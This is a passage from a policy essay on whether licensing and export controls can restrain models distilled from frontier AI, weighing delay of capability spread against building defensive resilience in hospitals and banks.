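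Commerce has come fairly close to controlling distilled models. In January 2025 it published a framework that would have controlled the parameters of the most advanced closed models, including some that foreign companies trained on American chips, but it announced in May that it would rescind the rule. In June 2026, according to an analysis that Hansen cites, it told Anthropic to get an export licence before letting any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, use either of two models. If using a model can be a controlled export, extending control to what somebody makes with its answers would be a smaller change, but it would still need a new rule.

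The Huawei rule was effective because chip factories continually need equipment, parts and service from a few suppliers. Scher and colleagues note that Taiwan's TSMC has around 90% of the market for the most advanced logic chips, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines used to produce them. A factory that broke the rule could lose supplies it cannot replace. A distiller, however, needs nothing more from A once it has the answers. It will want answers from A's next model, but A has already banned it, so threatening to cut off access adds little. The United States can still deny the distiller chips and customers, without having to prove which model was distilled from which.

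### Should licensing accept that abilities spread?

Some researchers would spend less effort on controlling descendants and more on preparing for them. In a 2025 essay, *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse*, Helen Toner argued that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls so quickly that preventing that ability from spreading would take increasingly intrusive controls. Toner argued that governments should instead strengthen defences during the "adaptation buffer", the time between a dangerous ability's first appearance and its wide availability.

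The trend in computing requirements supports this. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. If that continued, matching A's $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP model without distillation would take about $1.9 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP after three years, which is below the American threshold. Scher and colleagues accept that ordinary consumer computers would eventually be powerful enough to be dangerous, and that monitoring them would be morally undesirable. They would restrict research to keep consumer computers from reaching that point, which is a much more drastic policy than licensing.

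In late September and early October 2026, attackers breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. Public reports cited by the House Committee on Homeland Security say the attackers used an open-source Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. A new licence could not have withdrawn copies of the model already in circulation, but better security at the banks might have stopped the attack.

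Scher and colleagues reply that resilience will sometimes fail. Some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, may favour attackers so strongly that defence is infeasible. In cybersecurity, defenders may eventually secure every critical system, but attackers could have capable models well before then.

Even a short delay can matter in that second situation. Say a new model can find serious flaws in hospital software, and hospitals need nine months to fix them. If an unprotected student acquires the ability after five months, hospitals are exposed for four months. Delaying the student by three months cuts the exposure to one month. The example is plausible, because Zhipu took about five months to approach Mythos Preview at building exploits.

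For other risks, a few months may not be enough. Hansen hopes that slowing distillers would give American companies time to test their models more thoroughly, and argues that a timely policy may matter more than a perfect one. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risks of superintelligent AI very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland concludes that an international agreement is probably necessary. If that is right, even stopping distillation altogether would gain far too little time.

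Delay also harms defenders, because they use cheap models too. A small hospital that cannot afford the best commercial model might rely on an open-weight student model to check its software for flaws, and a hosting ban could take away that model along with the attackers' easiest source of models.

Licensing and resilience support each other in one practical way. A regulator that tests A's model before release learns what the model can do months before most students have the same capabilities. If the regulator promptly warns the most exposed hospitals and banks, they have more time to prepare for every descendant, including those whose developers never apply for a licence.
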